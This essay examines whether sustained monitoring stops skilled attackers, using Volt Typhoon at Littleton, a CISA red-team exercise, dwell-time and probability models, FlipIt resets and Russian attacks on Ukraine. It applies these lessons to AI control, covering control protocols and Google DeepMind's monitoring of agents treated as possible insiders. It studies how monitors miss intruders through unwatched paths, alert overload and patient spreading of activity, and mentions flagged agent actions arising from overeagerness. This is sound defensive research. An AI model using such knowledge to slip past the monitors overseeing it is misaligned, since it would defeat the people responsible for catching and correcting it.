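# Whether Sustained Monitoring Defeats Skilled Attackers, and What the Evidence Implies for AI Control

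## What it would mean for defenders to win

Organisations protect their computer networks partly with barriers and partly by watching for intruders. How well this monitoring works against a skilled attacker with a specific target is an empirical question. It now also matters to AI control, a field whose researchers try to keep an AI model safe to use even if the model is working against them. The answer depends on what counts as winning. If an intruder roams a network for months but never does any damage, the defenders have won if their goal was to prevent damage, but not if it was to catch intruders quickly.

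A small American utility shows the difficulty. In November 2023 the FBI told the head of the electricity and water departments in Littleton, Massachusetts, that Littleton was among about 200 victims of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, according to the American Public Power Association, the trade body for community-owned utilities. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the intruders had been inside since February, collecting data on operating procedures and the physical layout of the grid. Dragos, the security firm that supplied the utility's sensors, traced them to a point close to the systems that run the utility's equipment. A year later the utility knew of no harm to itself or its customers.

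### Four results

Whether Littleton won depends on which of four goals we mean. Defenders can keep an attacker out, so that no intruder gets a foothold. They can notice an attacker who is already inside. They can contain the attacker, by limiting how far the intruder can go from there or by throwing the intruder out. Finally, they can deny the attacker's objective, whether that was data, destruction or a position to use later. The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security centre, works from a similar list: its architects usually try to make a first compromise difficult, limit its impact, make disruption difficult and make detection easy.

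Littleton failed to keep the intruders out. It did not detect them itself, although its sensors had been running for a month or two and, after the FBI called, helped confirm where the intruders had been. Containment came late, partly because federal officials chose to keep studying the intruders, which left the network exposed for about another month. Whether the defenders denied Volt Typhoon its objective depends on what that objective was. If it wanted to cut the power one day, it had not yet tried, so the fact that the power stayed on is no evidence about the defences. If it wanted information and lasting access, it got a good deal of both.

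Other cases mix success and failure differently. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent a red team against a large federal agency without warning its defenders. A red team is a group authorised to attack an organisation to test it and, according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, to show what works for the defenders. Some of the agency's system administrators spent weeks investigating odd network behaviour that the team had caused. The team saw this and set up its access again elsewhere. The administrators did not contain the intrusion, and the agency's security staff did not know about the investigation. The reverse also happens. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes intruders at a Polish heat and power plant who had a long-established presence but failed in December 2025 at the last step, destroying data.

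The standard measure of how quickly defenders notice an intruder is dwell time, the number of days between entry and discovery. Analysts usually quote the median across many cases, as Reed (2023) explains. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the incident-response firm's own investigations, gives a median of 14 days for 2025, but 122 for espionage. Dwell time ends at discovery even when the defender didn't make it. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker, who was demanding payment. The figure also depends on which date counts as discovery. SecurityWeek reports a dwell time of more than 300 days for Littleton's intruders, but at most 289 days passed between February 1 and the FBI's call. The larger number probably includes some of the following weeks, when federal officials were watching.

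### How an intrusion unfolds

Most intrusions follow a similar course. ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the non-profit MITRE, sorts attackers' behaviour under fifteen goals. Rob Joyce, who ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2016, described six phases in a talk that Schneier summarised in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*. The four main steps are entry, spread, gaining privileges and acting.

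An intruder may get in through a flaw in a machine that faces the internet, a deceptive email or phone call, or a stolen password. This rarely gets them straight to their target. They may start on one employee's workstation, with access to little that matters. From there they explore, move to other machines and look for accounts with wider powers. A newly reached machine may hold the password to a more powerful account, which in turn gives access to more machines. An administrator's account is especially useful because it can reach almost anything on the network and its activity can pass for maintenance. These steps come before the intruder copies data, destroys it or interferes with whatever the network controls.

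At a power company, that last step may also require moving from office computers into operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as turbines and substations. NIST's glossary definition also includes building management and fire control systems. An intruder who reaches this equipment can cause effects outside the network, which is why Dragos's finding about Littleton was alarming even though nothing had broken.

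Every step leaves traces, which defenders collect in four kinds of logs. Host logs record what ran on each machine, internal network logs record which machines exchanged traffic, outbound logs record traffic leaving for the internet, and authentication logs record who signed in and where. The federal agency needed all four to work out how far CISA's team had got. The 90 days of log retention that Mandiant describes as standard would not cover an entry ten months earlier.

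Endpoint detection is software installed on computers that records activity and raises alerts or blocks hostile behaviour. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a White House memorandum, told US agencies to adopt it and described continuous monitoring combined with "rules-based automated response". *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) points out that routers and the devices that handle remote connections typically lack endpoint detection, and that espionage groups deliberately target them. Sensors that monitor network traffic can fill part of this gap. In a large organisation, the alerts go to a security operations centre, a staffed team that decides which to investigate and what to do next.

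Intruders try to defeat monitoring, and MITRE's catalogue has one heading for hiding and another for damaging tools so that defenders "can't see or trust what's happening". An attacker needs only one way in, but defenders may get several chances to catch someone who is already inside. How to weigh these against each other is an old argument known as the defender's dilemma.

### Watching and barriers

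Many of the protections that stop attackers are structural barriers, which work without anyone paying attention, such as a second login factor, a network divided into separate parts, or an account that lacks the power to do harm. Vigilance means that people or software keep watching for hostile activity and are ready to act on what they find. The administrators who studied the red team's traffic were watching, but they were not very ready to act.

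Boing Boing's *Head of NSA's hacker squad explains how to armor networks* (2016) relayed Joyce's advice to defenders, which covered both barriers and monitoring. Most of it concerned barriers. He recommended giving access to important systems only to those who need it, dividing the network, installing security updates, allowing only approved programs to run, and removing passwords written into software. He also recommended a device that records network traffic from outside the machines an intruder might control, and a clever administrator who reads the records. He was speaking as an attacker, which gives the list some authority, though Schneier asked why the NSA had put him forward at all.

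In CISA's exercise, a barrier held up the red team even though defenders had not spotted it at the boundary. The team got in through an unpatched web server and took over the whole section of the network behind it, but it could not cross into the agency's Windows systems because it had no valid credentials for them. It eventually entered the Windows side by sending deceptive emails to staff, one of whom fell for the ruse. A barrier often forces a determined attacker to find another route, which takes time and creates more activity for defenders to notice.

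Endpoint detection falls between vigilance and barriers. When it raises an alert and waits for an analyst, it is part of vigilance. When it blocks a program automatically, it works without an analyst, much as a barrier does, but it still has to recognise the program as hostile, whereas a segmented network stops unfamiliar attacks as well as familiar ones. An automatic block is therefore good evidence for automated monitoring but much weaker evidence for human attention.

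### Attackers who choose their target

The kind of attacker matters as much as the kind of defence. An opportunistic attacker will accept any suitable victim. Mandiant describes criminal groups that use high-volume methods to gain footholds at many organisations, then sell them or hand them on. Against such a group, a defender may only need to be harder to break into than other organisations. A capable attacker, for the purposes of vigilance, is a skilled and funded adversary who has chosen this target and will keep trying. NIST calls this an *advanced persistent threat* and defines it partly as an adversary that pursues its objective repeatedly over a long period and "adapts to defenders' efforts to resist it".

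In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an attacker is set on a particular target or would move on after a failure. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told reporters that Volt Typhoon's choice of telecommunications and power companies was "not a spray and pray" (Fortune, 2024). But Littleton generates no electricity, and its manager could not see why anyone would bother with it. The group may have chosen the industry carefully and then entered whichever utilities were easiest; Littleton had a firewall that a contractor had not finished patching. Nobody outside the group knows whether it would have come back if the firewall had held. Stopping an attacker who would have moved on after one failure is little evidence that defenders can stop one who would keep trying.

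### AI control and why it borrows from security

Much research on AI safety concerns alignment, or training a model to behave as people intend. AI control allows for the possibility that this training has failed, and uses measures meant to keep the use of a model safe even if the model is trying to defeat them. A control protocol specifies what the model may do, what is checked, and what happens after an alert. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, defines such protocols as safety measures "robust to intentional subversion by AI systems".

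Google DeepMind's plan for the agents it uses internally is one example of what this could look like. In the plan, which *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes, trusted AI systems review a working agent's reasoning and actions. They can review low-risk, easily undone actions afterwards, but they must check the most dangerous ones beforehand so that they can block them. The plan treats the agent as a possible insider, an adversary who already has legitimate access and does legitimate work, and bases its list of threats on MITRE's catalogue.

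"We borrow a lot from security," Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on safety and alignment, told Kahn (2026) in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*. The main reason is that computer security and AI control both have to assume an opponent who looks for weak points and changes methods after a failure, whereas most safety engineering deals with hazards, such as storms, that do not respond to the defences. A defence that stopped an opponent's earlier attempts may therefore do little against later ones.

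Security also has a longer record than AI control, because human attackers have spent years attacking real organisations. In AI control, Shah and Flynn report that their monitoring system has examined a million coding tasks, and that most of the events it flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness to finish the job, with no hostile intent. The AI Security Institute describes red teams that test protocols using stand-in models in simulated settings.

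The four results need some adjustment to fit an AI model. Keeping the attacker out largely doesn't apply, because the organisation has let the model in to do useful work. The nearest equivalent is to limit what the model can reach. Noticing and containing apply directly. DeepMind tracks the share of activity it monitors, the share of misaligned behaviour it catches and the time it takes to respond. The first two concern noticing and the third concerns containment, but none directly measures whether a hostile model would have achieved its goal. The AI Security Institute thinks control methods do not reliably work beyond a certain level of capability, where the task becomes too hard for human auditors without further scientific progress.

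### What would count as evidence

The claim to test is that defenders who are prepared, resourced and watching defeat capable attackers who target them. A case supports this claim only if a capable attacker was really trying, the defenders' own monitoring revealed the attack, and their response kept the attacker from reaching the objective. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because a barrier might have stopped the attack anyway. Comparisons would be stronger evidence than single cases, such as comparing one attacker's results at several sites with different monitoring, or a red team's results against the same organisation before and after it staffs an operations centre. Experiments can test the narrower question of whether people watching for something rare keep noticing it.

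Evidence against the claim would include capable attackers reaching their objectives in networks with well-staffed security teams, or staying in those networks for months until an outsider alerted the organisation. It would also include attacks that a barrier stopped without the security team noticing, since monitoring played no part in stopping them.

Many cases provide little evidence either way. Littleton was a small utility that, by its manager's account, lacked the staff to build a secure network, so its failure to notice Volt Typhoon is weak evidence of what prepared defenders can do. A year with no detected intrusions does not show that defenders succeeded, because an undiscovered intrusion looks the same to them as no intrusion. The absence of damage does not show success either if the attacker has not yet tried to cause any.

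"Prepared" is the hardest word in the claim to define. If every defeat is taken to show that the defenders were not vigilant enough, no evidence could refute the claim, so preparedness has to be judged by the staff, coverage and rehearsed response in place before the attack. The federal agency in CISA's red-team exercise is hard to classify even by that standard. It had an operations centre and endpoint detection software, which caught several of the red team's tools, including the one delivered in the first phishing email. But reading those alerts was not always part of the defenders' daily routine, and when the red team revealed itself five months into the exercise, they did not appear to be looking for it.

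## What theory predicts about attack and defence

The case for pessimism about defence starts from the fact that an organisation has thousands of machines, accounts and employees to protect, and an intruder needs to get past only one of them. Security specialists call this the defender's dilemma, and a RAND Corporation report on cybersecurity, Libicki, Ablon and Webb's *The Defender's Dilemma*, is named after it.

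Bejtlich (2009) argued in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* that the defender's dilemma reverses once an intruder is inside. The intruder leaves many traces, and the defender has to detect only one of them to begin a response. Bejtlich called this the intruder's dilemma. It gets worse as the intrusion spreads. Every extra machine adds traces, so someone is more likely to notice a large incident than a small one.

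Both can be true because an attacker has to get past all the defences within a campaign, but may need only one campaign to succeed, as Lohn (2025) explains in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*.

### An attack in ten steps

A small model covers both dilemmas. Suppose an attack takes n steps, each step raises an alert with probability p, and the defenders act on each alert with probability r. The attacker gets through one step safely with probability 1 − pr, and through all n steps with probability (1 − pr)^n.

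If an attack has ten steps, each with a 20% chance of raising an alert, and defenders act on half of their alerts, the attacker escapes about 35% of the time. Acting on every alert cuts that to about 11% without any change to the detectors. Doubling the alert rate to 40% while still ignoring half of the alerts has the same effect, because the two rates affect escape only through their product. An organisation that buys better sensors without adding anyone to read the alerts may therefore gain much less than it expects.

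The defender's dilemma comes from the same arithmetic with the roles swapped. If 1% of employees would open a malicious attachment, an attacker who writes to 300 of them gets in about 95% of the time. Before entry, the attacker has the advantage of many chances and needs only one to succeed, but after entry the defenders have that advantage.

"Acting on an alert" must mean stopping the attack, which is a stronger condition than the one in Bejtlich's dilemma. The administrators in CISA's exercise investigated the red team's traffic for weeks but contained nothing, so in this model they did not act. If a response takes as long as three of the attacker's steps, only alerts from the first seven steps come in time, and the attacker's chance of escape rises from 11% to 21%.

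Defenders partly determine how many steps an attack takes. Dividing the network or restricting accounts adds steps, which gives the people watching more chances to detect the attacker. Lohn's example of an attack with few steps is Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read other users' private information directly from websites' servers, with few other defences in the way. An attack with a single step escapes detection 80% of the time, even if the defenders act on every alert.

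Some security specialists object to this sort of calculation because attackers act deliberately, not at random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that deliberate attacks still leave both sides uncertain, and that the probabilities describe this uncertainty. The attacker has incomplete knowledge of the system, and the system's owner does not know what the attacker will do or when. The reply is a good one, but it doesn't justify every assumption in the formula. The weakest assumption is that the outcome of each step is independent of the others.

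### Paths nobody watches

Suppose half of attackers find a path that nobody monitors. The rest face the ten steps above and defenders who act on every alert. Everyone in the first group escapes, along with 11% of the second, so about 55% of attackers escape overall.

Better detection on the monitored path hardly helps. Doubling the alert rate there to 40% reduces the total only to about 50%, whereas halving the share of attackers who find the unmonitored path, from a half to a quarter, reduces it to 33%. Routers and remote-access devices are one such unmonitored path because they typically lack endpoint detection, so a network sensor beside them is more useful than a better alarm on machines that already have one.

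A capable attacker will also look for such a path, so the share is probably higher for the attackers who matter most. Lohn quotes the NSA's Rob Joyce as saying that his people took the time to know a network better than the people who designed it and the people securing it.

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to make software reliable by running two different versions side by side. If each version fails once in a thousand uses, and the failures are independent, both fail at once only once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments found smaller gains than this, because real versions tended to fail on the same inputs. The pairs were still much more reliable on average than single versions. Layers of monitoring can share causes of failure in the same way, for instance if they all read the same logs or come from the same supplier.

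Littlewood and Strigini's best remedy is to choose each layer for its strength against the attacks most likely to get through the others. In principle, such layers could stop more attacks than layers that fail independently, because one layer would catch the attacks another missed. But the designers have to know where each layer is weak, and an attacker who has studied the network may know this better than they do.

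### Attackers who try again

A defence that stops almost every attempt can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, if the attempts are independent. On the same assumption, an attacker who runs seven separate campaigns against the defence with the 11% escape rate is more likely than not to get at least one through.

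Whether the attempts can reasonably be treated as independent depends on what the 1% represents. If it represents luck, such as whether a tired employee opens a particular email, trying again raises the attacker's chance of success. But if it means that 1% of organisations have the one flaw this attacker knows how to use, the hundredth attempt on an organisation without that flaw fails for the same reason as the first, and the overall chance of success stays at 1%.

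Defenders can also learn between attempts. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the defence company Lockheed Martin, base a strategy on this in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They divide an intrusion into seven phases, from researching the target to acting on the objective, and call the sequence a kill chain because blocking any phase stops the attack. Attackers reuse tools and servers to keep their costs down, so a defender who works out every phase of a failed attack, including those the attacker never reached, can block the reused parts next time. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that persistent attackers "have no inherent advantage over defenders".

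They illustrate this with three attempts from one campaign. In December the defenders blocked the delivery of a malicious file, then studied it and found that it used a previously unknown flaw. In March the attacker used the same flaw but changed the file and its delivery method, which got past December's defences. The attempt still failed because the defenders had by then prepared for the flaw. By June the defenders had protections at most phases of an attack.

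The attacker's total chance of success depends heavily on how much each failure reduces the next attempt's chance. If each failure halves it, an attacker who starts at 1% stays below a total of 2%, however many attempts follow. If each failure cuts it by only a tenth, the total levels off at a little under 10%. Hutchins and colleagues' conclusion depends on defenders adapting faster than attackers, and one campaign chosen to illustrate a method can't show how often they do. Attackers, too, learn from failures. Lohn thinks a failure does the attacker little harm unless it exposes techniques or servers that later campaigns need.

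### Why most alerts are false

In practice, r depends on how many alerts the defenders get, although the discussion so far has let them choose it. Most of those alerts come from harmless activity because the base rate, the share of all watched events that are hostile, is low.

A network might record a million events a day, ten of them hostile. If its detector catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, it produces about 1,000 false alerts a day and about ten true ones, so an analyst who opens an alert at random has about a 1% chance of finding an intruder. Catching every hostile event would add only one true alert every ten days, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove about 900 false alerts a day.

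Axelsson worked out this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) for a small site with a few dozen users. The site produced a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. A detector that caught every hostile record could wrongly flag no more than one harmless record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that caught 70% of hostile records would still have 58% of its alarms real. If the site allowed 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector more than missed intrusions do.

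Axelsson suspected that people would stop responding long before that point, and alert fatigue has since become a subject of its own. Even analysts who never tire have time to investigate only some of the alerts. If a team can investigate 100 of the 1,010 alerts in the first example and has no way of ranking them, r is about 0.1. In the ten-step attack, where each step has a 20% chance of raising an alert, the attacker then escapes 82% of the time. Making the detectors more sensitive may not help, because it raises p but can also add enough false alerts to lower r.

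Good teams do better than this by grouping alerts. If the million events are spread evenly over 1,000 machines, each machine gives about one false alert a day. If all ten hostile events happen on one machine, that machine gives about eleven alerts and stands out. The base rate improves because the analyst is judging 1,000 machines instead of a million events. A patient intruder can undo much of this improvement by spreading the ten events over several machines or several weeks. False alerts also tend to cluster, since one badly configured program can set off dozens on the same machine.

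The calculation also shows why a lack of alerts is weak evidence that a network is safe. When nearly all events are harmless, an event that raises no alert is almost certainly harmless, even if the detector is useless.

### Resetting without waiting for an alarm

If alerts are this unreliable, defenders might do better to remove intruders without detecting them first. They can change passwords, replace cryptographic keys or rebuild machines from clean copies on a schedule. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) presents a game for working out how often they should do this.

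In the game, an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a whole network. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, but neither sees the other's moves. A player finds out who held the resource only by moving again, and that move is wasted if the player already held it. The defender therefore has to decide when to move without knowing whether the attacker is in control. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus a fixed penalty for each move, averaged over time.

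Frequent resets can make attacking unprofitable. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues give the reset frequency needed, which depends on what a takeover costs the attacker. Suppose a takeover costs as much as ten days of control are worth. If the defender resets more often than every ten days, an attacker loses money on every takeover, even after learning exactly when the last reset happened and striking immediately. An attacker who cannot learn the timing arrives on average halfway between resets, so resetting more often than every twenty days is enough.

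When resetting that often takes too much effort, a regular schedule becomes a weakness, because an attacker who learns when the last reset happened can take over just after each one and hold the resource almost all the time. Bowers and colleagues therefore recommend random intervals over the common rule of changing passwords every 90 days. They also advise defenders to make their own moves easy and the attacker's hard. For example, a defender can restore a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one, in a couple of minutes, and can split a secret across several servers so that the attacker has to take over all of them. With one kind of random schedule, the defender's score rises from about 0.13 when both sides' moves take the same effort to 0.75 when the attacker's take four times as much.

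A scheduled reset is closer to a structural barrier than to vigilance, because it works even if nobody has noticed anything. Van Dijk and colleagues found that any information about the opponent's moves improves a player's score, so they advise defenders to monitor as well, partly to time their resets better. But their first recommendation is to design systems on the assumption that attackers will repeatedly take them over completely.

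Resets also strengthen the intruder's dilemma, because an attacker who wants lasting access has to keep getting back in. If an attacker has a 35% chance of completing ten steps undetected and has to repeat all ten after each of three resets, the chance of getting through all four rounds is only 1.5%. That estimate is optimistic for the defender, since an attacker who already knows the network would need fewer steps.

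The game models some attackers better than others. It treats each hour of control as worth the same, which is plausible for a spy who wants to keep reading email. But a saboteur needs control only once, for long enough to do the damage, and a reset doesn't recover data that an intruder has already copied. A state may also value a particular target so highly that a few hours of control would justify the effort of a takeover. Deterring it would mean resetting everything every few hours, which no organisation could sustain. A reset also has to remove all of the attacker's access. CISA's red team set up its access again elsewhere when administrators got close.

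### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investment equally. In these models, the increases first help the attacker and then the defender.

Their cyber example concerns undiscovered flaws in software. The attacker and the defender each search for flaws at random, the defender fixes whatever it finds, and the attacker can use only what the defender has missed. If a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N usable ones. In a system with ten flaws, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 when each finds eight, and zero when each finds all ten.

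When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few are left for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with an army defending a long border. A partial wall leaves gaps where an invader can concentrate its forces, so the last stretch of wall adds much more protection than the first.

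The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, which is untrue of most software. It also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, because its repairs remove the flaws the attacker would have used. This example is about repairs, but monitoring probably follows a similar curve. As long as half of attackers can find an unwatched path, better alarms elsewhere achieve little, and closing the last few gaps helps most.

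AI could move both sides along this curve by making flaws easier to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the short-term effect is ambiguous. More searching could favour attackers at first, but automated tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, which would favour defenders. In the long run, defenders would have the advantage if they could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

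Lohn considers a much wider range of effects. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then asked how AI would change each of these and 48 other claims about cyber conflict. He found no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence. Many of the effects he describes correspond to a quantity in the models above. AI that investigates alerts reliably and around the clock would raise r, most of all at organisations too small to staff a night shift. AI that speeds up intruders would leave defenders less time to respond. And if AI lets an attacker make 1,000 attempts where 100 were possible before, the defender has to cut the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.1% to keep the expected number of successful attacks the same.

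One of Lohn's examples shows how much depends on whether the attacker and defender find the same weaknesses. A defending AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, and a much weaker attacking AI finds a thousand. The attacker may have a way in, but only if at least one of its thousand is missing from the million. Lohn also warns that if many organisations use the same AI, it could repeat the same weak decision across their defences.

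Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, is more confident that AI favours defenders, especially against states. He has argued elsewhere that attackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. Here he sees attack as mostly deception and defence as mostly detection, and thinks AI is good at detection and poor at deception. As evidence he cites a Chinese state-sponsored operation in 2025 in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 targets and succeeded against only a few.

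That support is weaker than it looks. A few successes out of 30 would be a poor result against one chosen target, but a good one for an attacker who can easily try again. The argument about deception also rests on the limits of older models, which much stronger ones have since replaced. Maschmeyer himself says his forecast depends on AI development staying on its present course and on defenders patching flaws quickly enough to benefit from finding them.

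### What the evidence can measure

Red team exercises come closest to directly measuring the quantities in the step-by-step model. The team knows each step it took, so comparing its notes with the defenders' records can show how many steps raised an alert and how many alerts led to action. The results apply only to that team on that network, and a state attacker might raise fewer alerts. Organisations can count their own false alerts, and experiments can measure how well people keep noticing rare events.

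Records of real intrusions can show how long intruders stayed and who discovered them, but only for intrusions that were discovered. An alert rate calculated from those cases will be too high, because attackers who raised no alerts are missing from the data. For the same reason, incident reports can't show what share of attackers escape.

An average alert rate can also hide differences between attackers. An average of 20% per step might mean that every attacker faces a 20% risk, in which case 11% escape defenders who act on every alert. But if half of them face a 40% risk and the other half face none, about 50% escape. A red team can prove that an unwatched path exists by finding one, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists. Comparing one attacker's results at several sites partly avoids this problem, because the attacker's skill stays roughly the same.

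The hardest quantities to measure are how often capable attackers try, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and what access is worth to them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that mass vandalism produces enough data for forecasts, but that extrapolating to one-off attacks by hostile governments is "close to impossible". They still think models that use these quantities are useful for comparing designs, since one design may do better across a wide range of plausible numbers. Calculating the thresholds in FlipIt, however, requires an actual figure for the attacker's costs, and Lohn notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by six orders of magnitude.

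## Attacks on Ukraine's infrastructure since 2015

Russian state hackers have attacked Ukraine's power companies, telephone networks and government records for more than a decade, so the country's defenders have had the motive and the time to prepare. Sandworm, a unit of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, carried out most of the destructive attacks and is clearly a capable attacker.

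The table shows how seven attacks scored on the four results. An attack counts as noticed only if defenders noticed it before the damage began, because a blackout is obvious even without monitoring.

| Attack | Kept out? | Noticed in time? | Contained? | Objective denied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distributors, December 2015 | No | No | No | No: 225,000 customers lost power for hours |
| Substation near Kyiv, December 2016 | No | No | No | Partly: about an hour's outage, apparently less than planned |
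| Energy company, April 2022 | No | Yes | Disputed | Mostly: no confirmed blackout |
| Power organisation, October 2022 | No | No | No | No: outage during missile strikes |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | No | No | No | No: 24 million customers lost service |
| State registers, December 2024 | No | No | Too late | No: weeks of disruption |
| Railways, March 2025 | No | Unknown | Partly | Partly: ticket sales failed, trains ran |

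All seven intruders got in, but failed attempts seldom make the news, so the first column doesn't show how often Ukrainian defences keep attackers out.

### The blackouts of 2015 and 2016

On December 23, 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies, striking all three within half an hour. At one company they disconnected 30 substations for three hours. According to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, these were the first publicly acknowledged cyber attacks to cause power outages. The attackers operated the companies' own control systems remotely, probably with passwords stolen from staff. They also tried to slow the repairs by erasing computers and ruining communication devices at substations.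 They flooded one call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report the outage.

The attackers may have been inside the companies' networks for six months or more. SANS and E-ISAC, relying partly on press reports, found no sign that anyone continuously monitored the control networks or that remote connections into them required a second login factor. The attack shows what a capable attacker can do when continuous monitoring and fairly basic login protection are both missing, so it is weak evidence about how prepared defenders would fare. The analysts thought the attackers' greatest strength was the patience to study three companies at length and then strike them together.

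The companies' engineers limited the damage by running the grid by hand. They restored power within hours, although the companies were still working under constraints two months later. SANS and E-ISAC rate the impact as low relative to the whole Ukrainian grid.

CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that American officials interviewed staff at six organisations and learned that the hackers had also entered three others without disrupting their operations. Defenders may have stopped the attackers at those three, but it is equally possible that the attackers had no plans for them or were saving the access for later. The interviews do not show which explanation is correct.

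A year later, on the night of December 17, 2016, attackers struck a substation near Kyiv that belonged to the national grid operator. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, a case entry from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, notes that Dragos attributes the attack to a group directly associated with Sandworm. Part of the capital lost power for about an hour, until engineers restored it by hand. The attackers had worked the controls themselves in 2015, but this time they used malware built to operate grid equipment. US-CERT's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017), a warning from the American government, called the malware "a new, highly capable" attack platform.

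Dragos re-examined the attack in 2019 and concluded that the attackers had intended to do much more than cut power for an hour. They had also tried to disable devices that protect the substation's equipment, which could have led to physical damage when engineers restored power. That attempt failed, apparently because of mistakes in the attackers' own software rather than anything done by the people monitoring the network.

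### The attack reported as foiled

The best-known success for Ukraine's defenders came in April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. CERT-UA, Ukraine's national cyber incident response team, and the Slovak security company ESET announced that they had stopped Sandworm from sabotaging an energy company. Sandworm's hackers had broken in by February at the latest. They had set a new version of the 2016 malware to disconnect substations on the evening of Friday, April 8. They had also prepared wipers, which are malicious programs that destroy data, to disable the company's computers. A Ukrainian energy official said that about two million people would have lost power if the attack had worked.

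MIT Technology Review, however, reported on a leaked notice that CERT-UA had earlier sent privately to foreign partners. According to the notice, the attackers had temporarily switched off nine substations. Officials at the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP), CERT-UA's parent agency, called the notice preliminary and its account of the substations mistaken.

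If the public account is right, defenders found the intruders and stopped them before they reached the controls. If the notice is right, the attackers reached the controls and the operators recovered quickly, which would be more a success for recovery than for monitoring. In both accounts, the attackers spent at least five weeks inside the network but failed to cause a large blackout.

The public accounts also don't make clear how the company first learned of the intruders. Specialists from ESET and Microsoft helped with the response. The case supports the claim that watchful defenders beat capable attackers if one of the company's own analysts spotted something odd, but if a foreign partner passed on a warning, it mainly shows the value of well-informed partners.

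### Later attacks on power and heating

Six months later, on October 10, 2022, Sandworm did cause an outage by tripping circuit breakers at a Ukrainian power organisation. Russia began mass missile strikes on the country's infrastructure the same day. Mandiant, which investigated, found that the hackers had entered by June and may have had access to the substation control system for up to three months. Two days after the outage, the hackers released a wiper in the organisation's office network, perhaps to destroy evidence.

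The defenders failed on all four results, and the public learned of it only when Mandiant published its findings 13 months later. During a missile campaign, few people will ask whether a power cut was caused by something other than missiles.

Two episodes from early 2024 give conflicting evidence on whether monitoring stops skilled attackers. In January, hackers cut the heating to about 600 apartment buildings in Lviv for nearly two days in freezing weather. Dragos, using information from Ukrainian investigators, concluded that the hackers had probably entered the heating company's network in April 2023, and criticised the company for not separating parts of that network. In March, CERT-UA found intruders at about 20 energy, water and heating facilities in ten regions and helped remove them. It believed that Sandworm meant to sabotage the sites to support missile strikes. If CERT-UA was right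 about the plan, this was a larger success than the one in April 2022, although it is hard to know what the intruders would have done next.

### Kyivstar, the state registers and the railways

Neglect is a poor explanation for the 2023 attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, though it may explain the 2015 blackout. On December 12, 2023, attackers wiped thousands of Kyivstar's servers and computers, and about 24 million customers lost service, many for days. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cyber security at the SBU, Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been inside since at least May and had probably had full access since November. He also described Kyivstar as a wealthy company that had invested heavily in security.

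An intruder who entered on the last day of May would have been inside for 195 days, well beyond the 122-day median that Mandiant gives for espionage cases in 2025. If the risk of discovery were the same every day, it would have to be below 0.4% for the intruder to have even a 50% chance of lasting that long. A single successful attack can't establish the true rate, because any intruders Kyivstar caught earlier would not appear in accounts of this attack. But Kyivstar's spending on security did not guarantee discovery, even over more than six months.

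The defenders did fairly well once they knew about the attack. Kyivstar restored its services within about eight days, and Vitiuk said the SBU helped it repel further attacks in the meantime. He also said the attack had not seriously affected the military, which used other means of communication.

A year later, on December 19, 2024, a cyberattack forced the justice ministry to suspend state registers that record property, companies, births and marriages. Officials attributed the attack to the GRU and said it had taken months to prepare. The ministry restored the registers in stages over several weeks. Switching them off may have contained the intruders, but it also caused much the same disruption an attacker might have sought, because people could not sell a flat or register a business.

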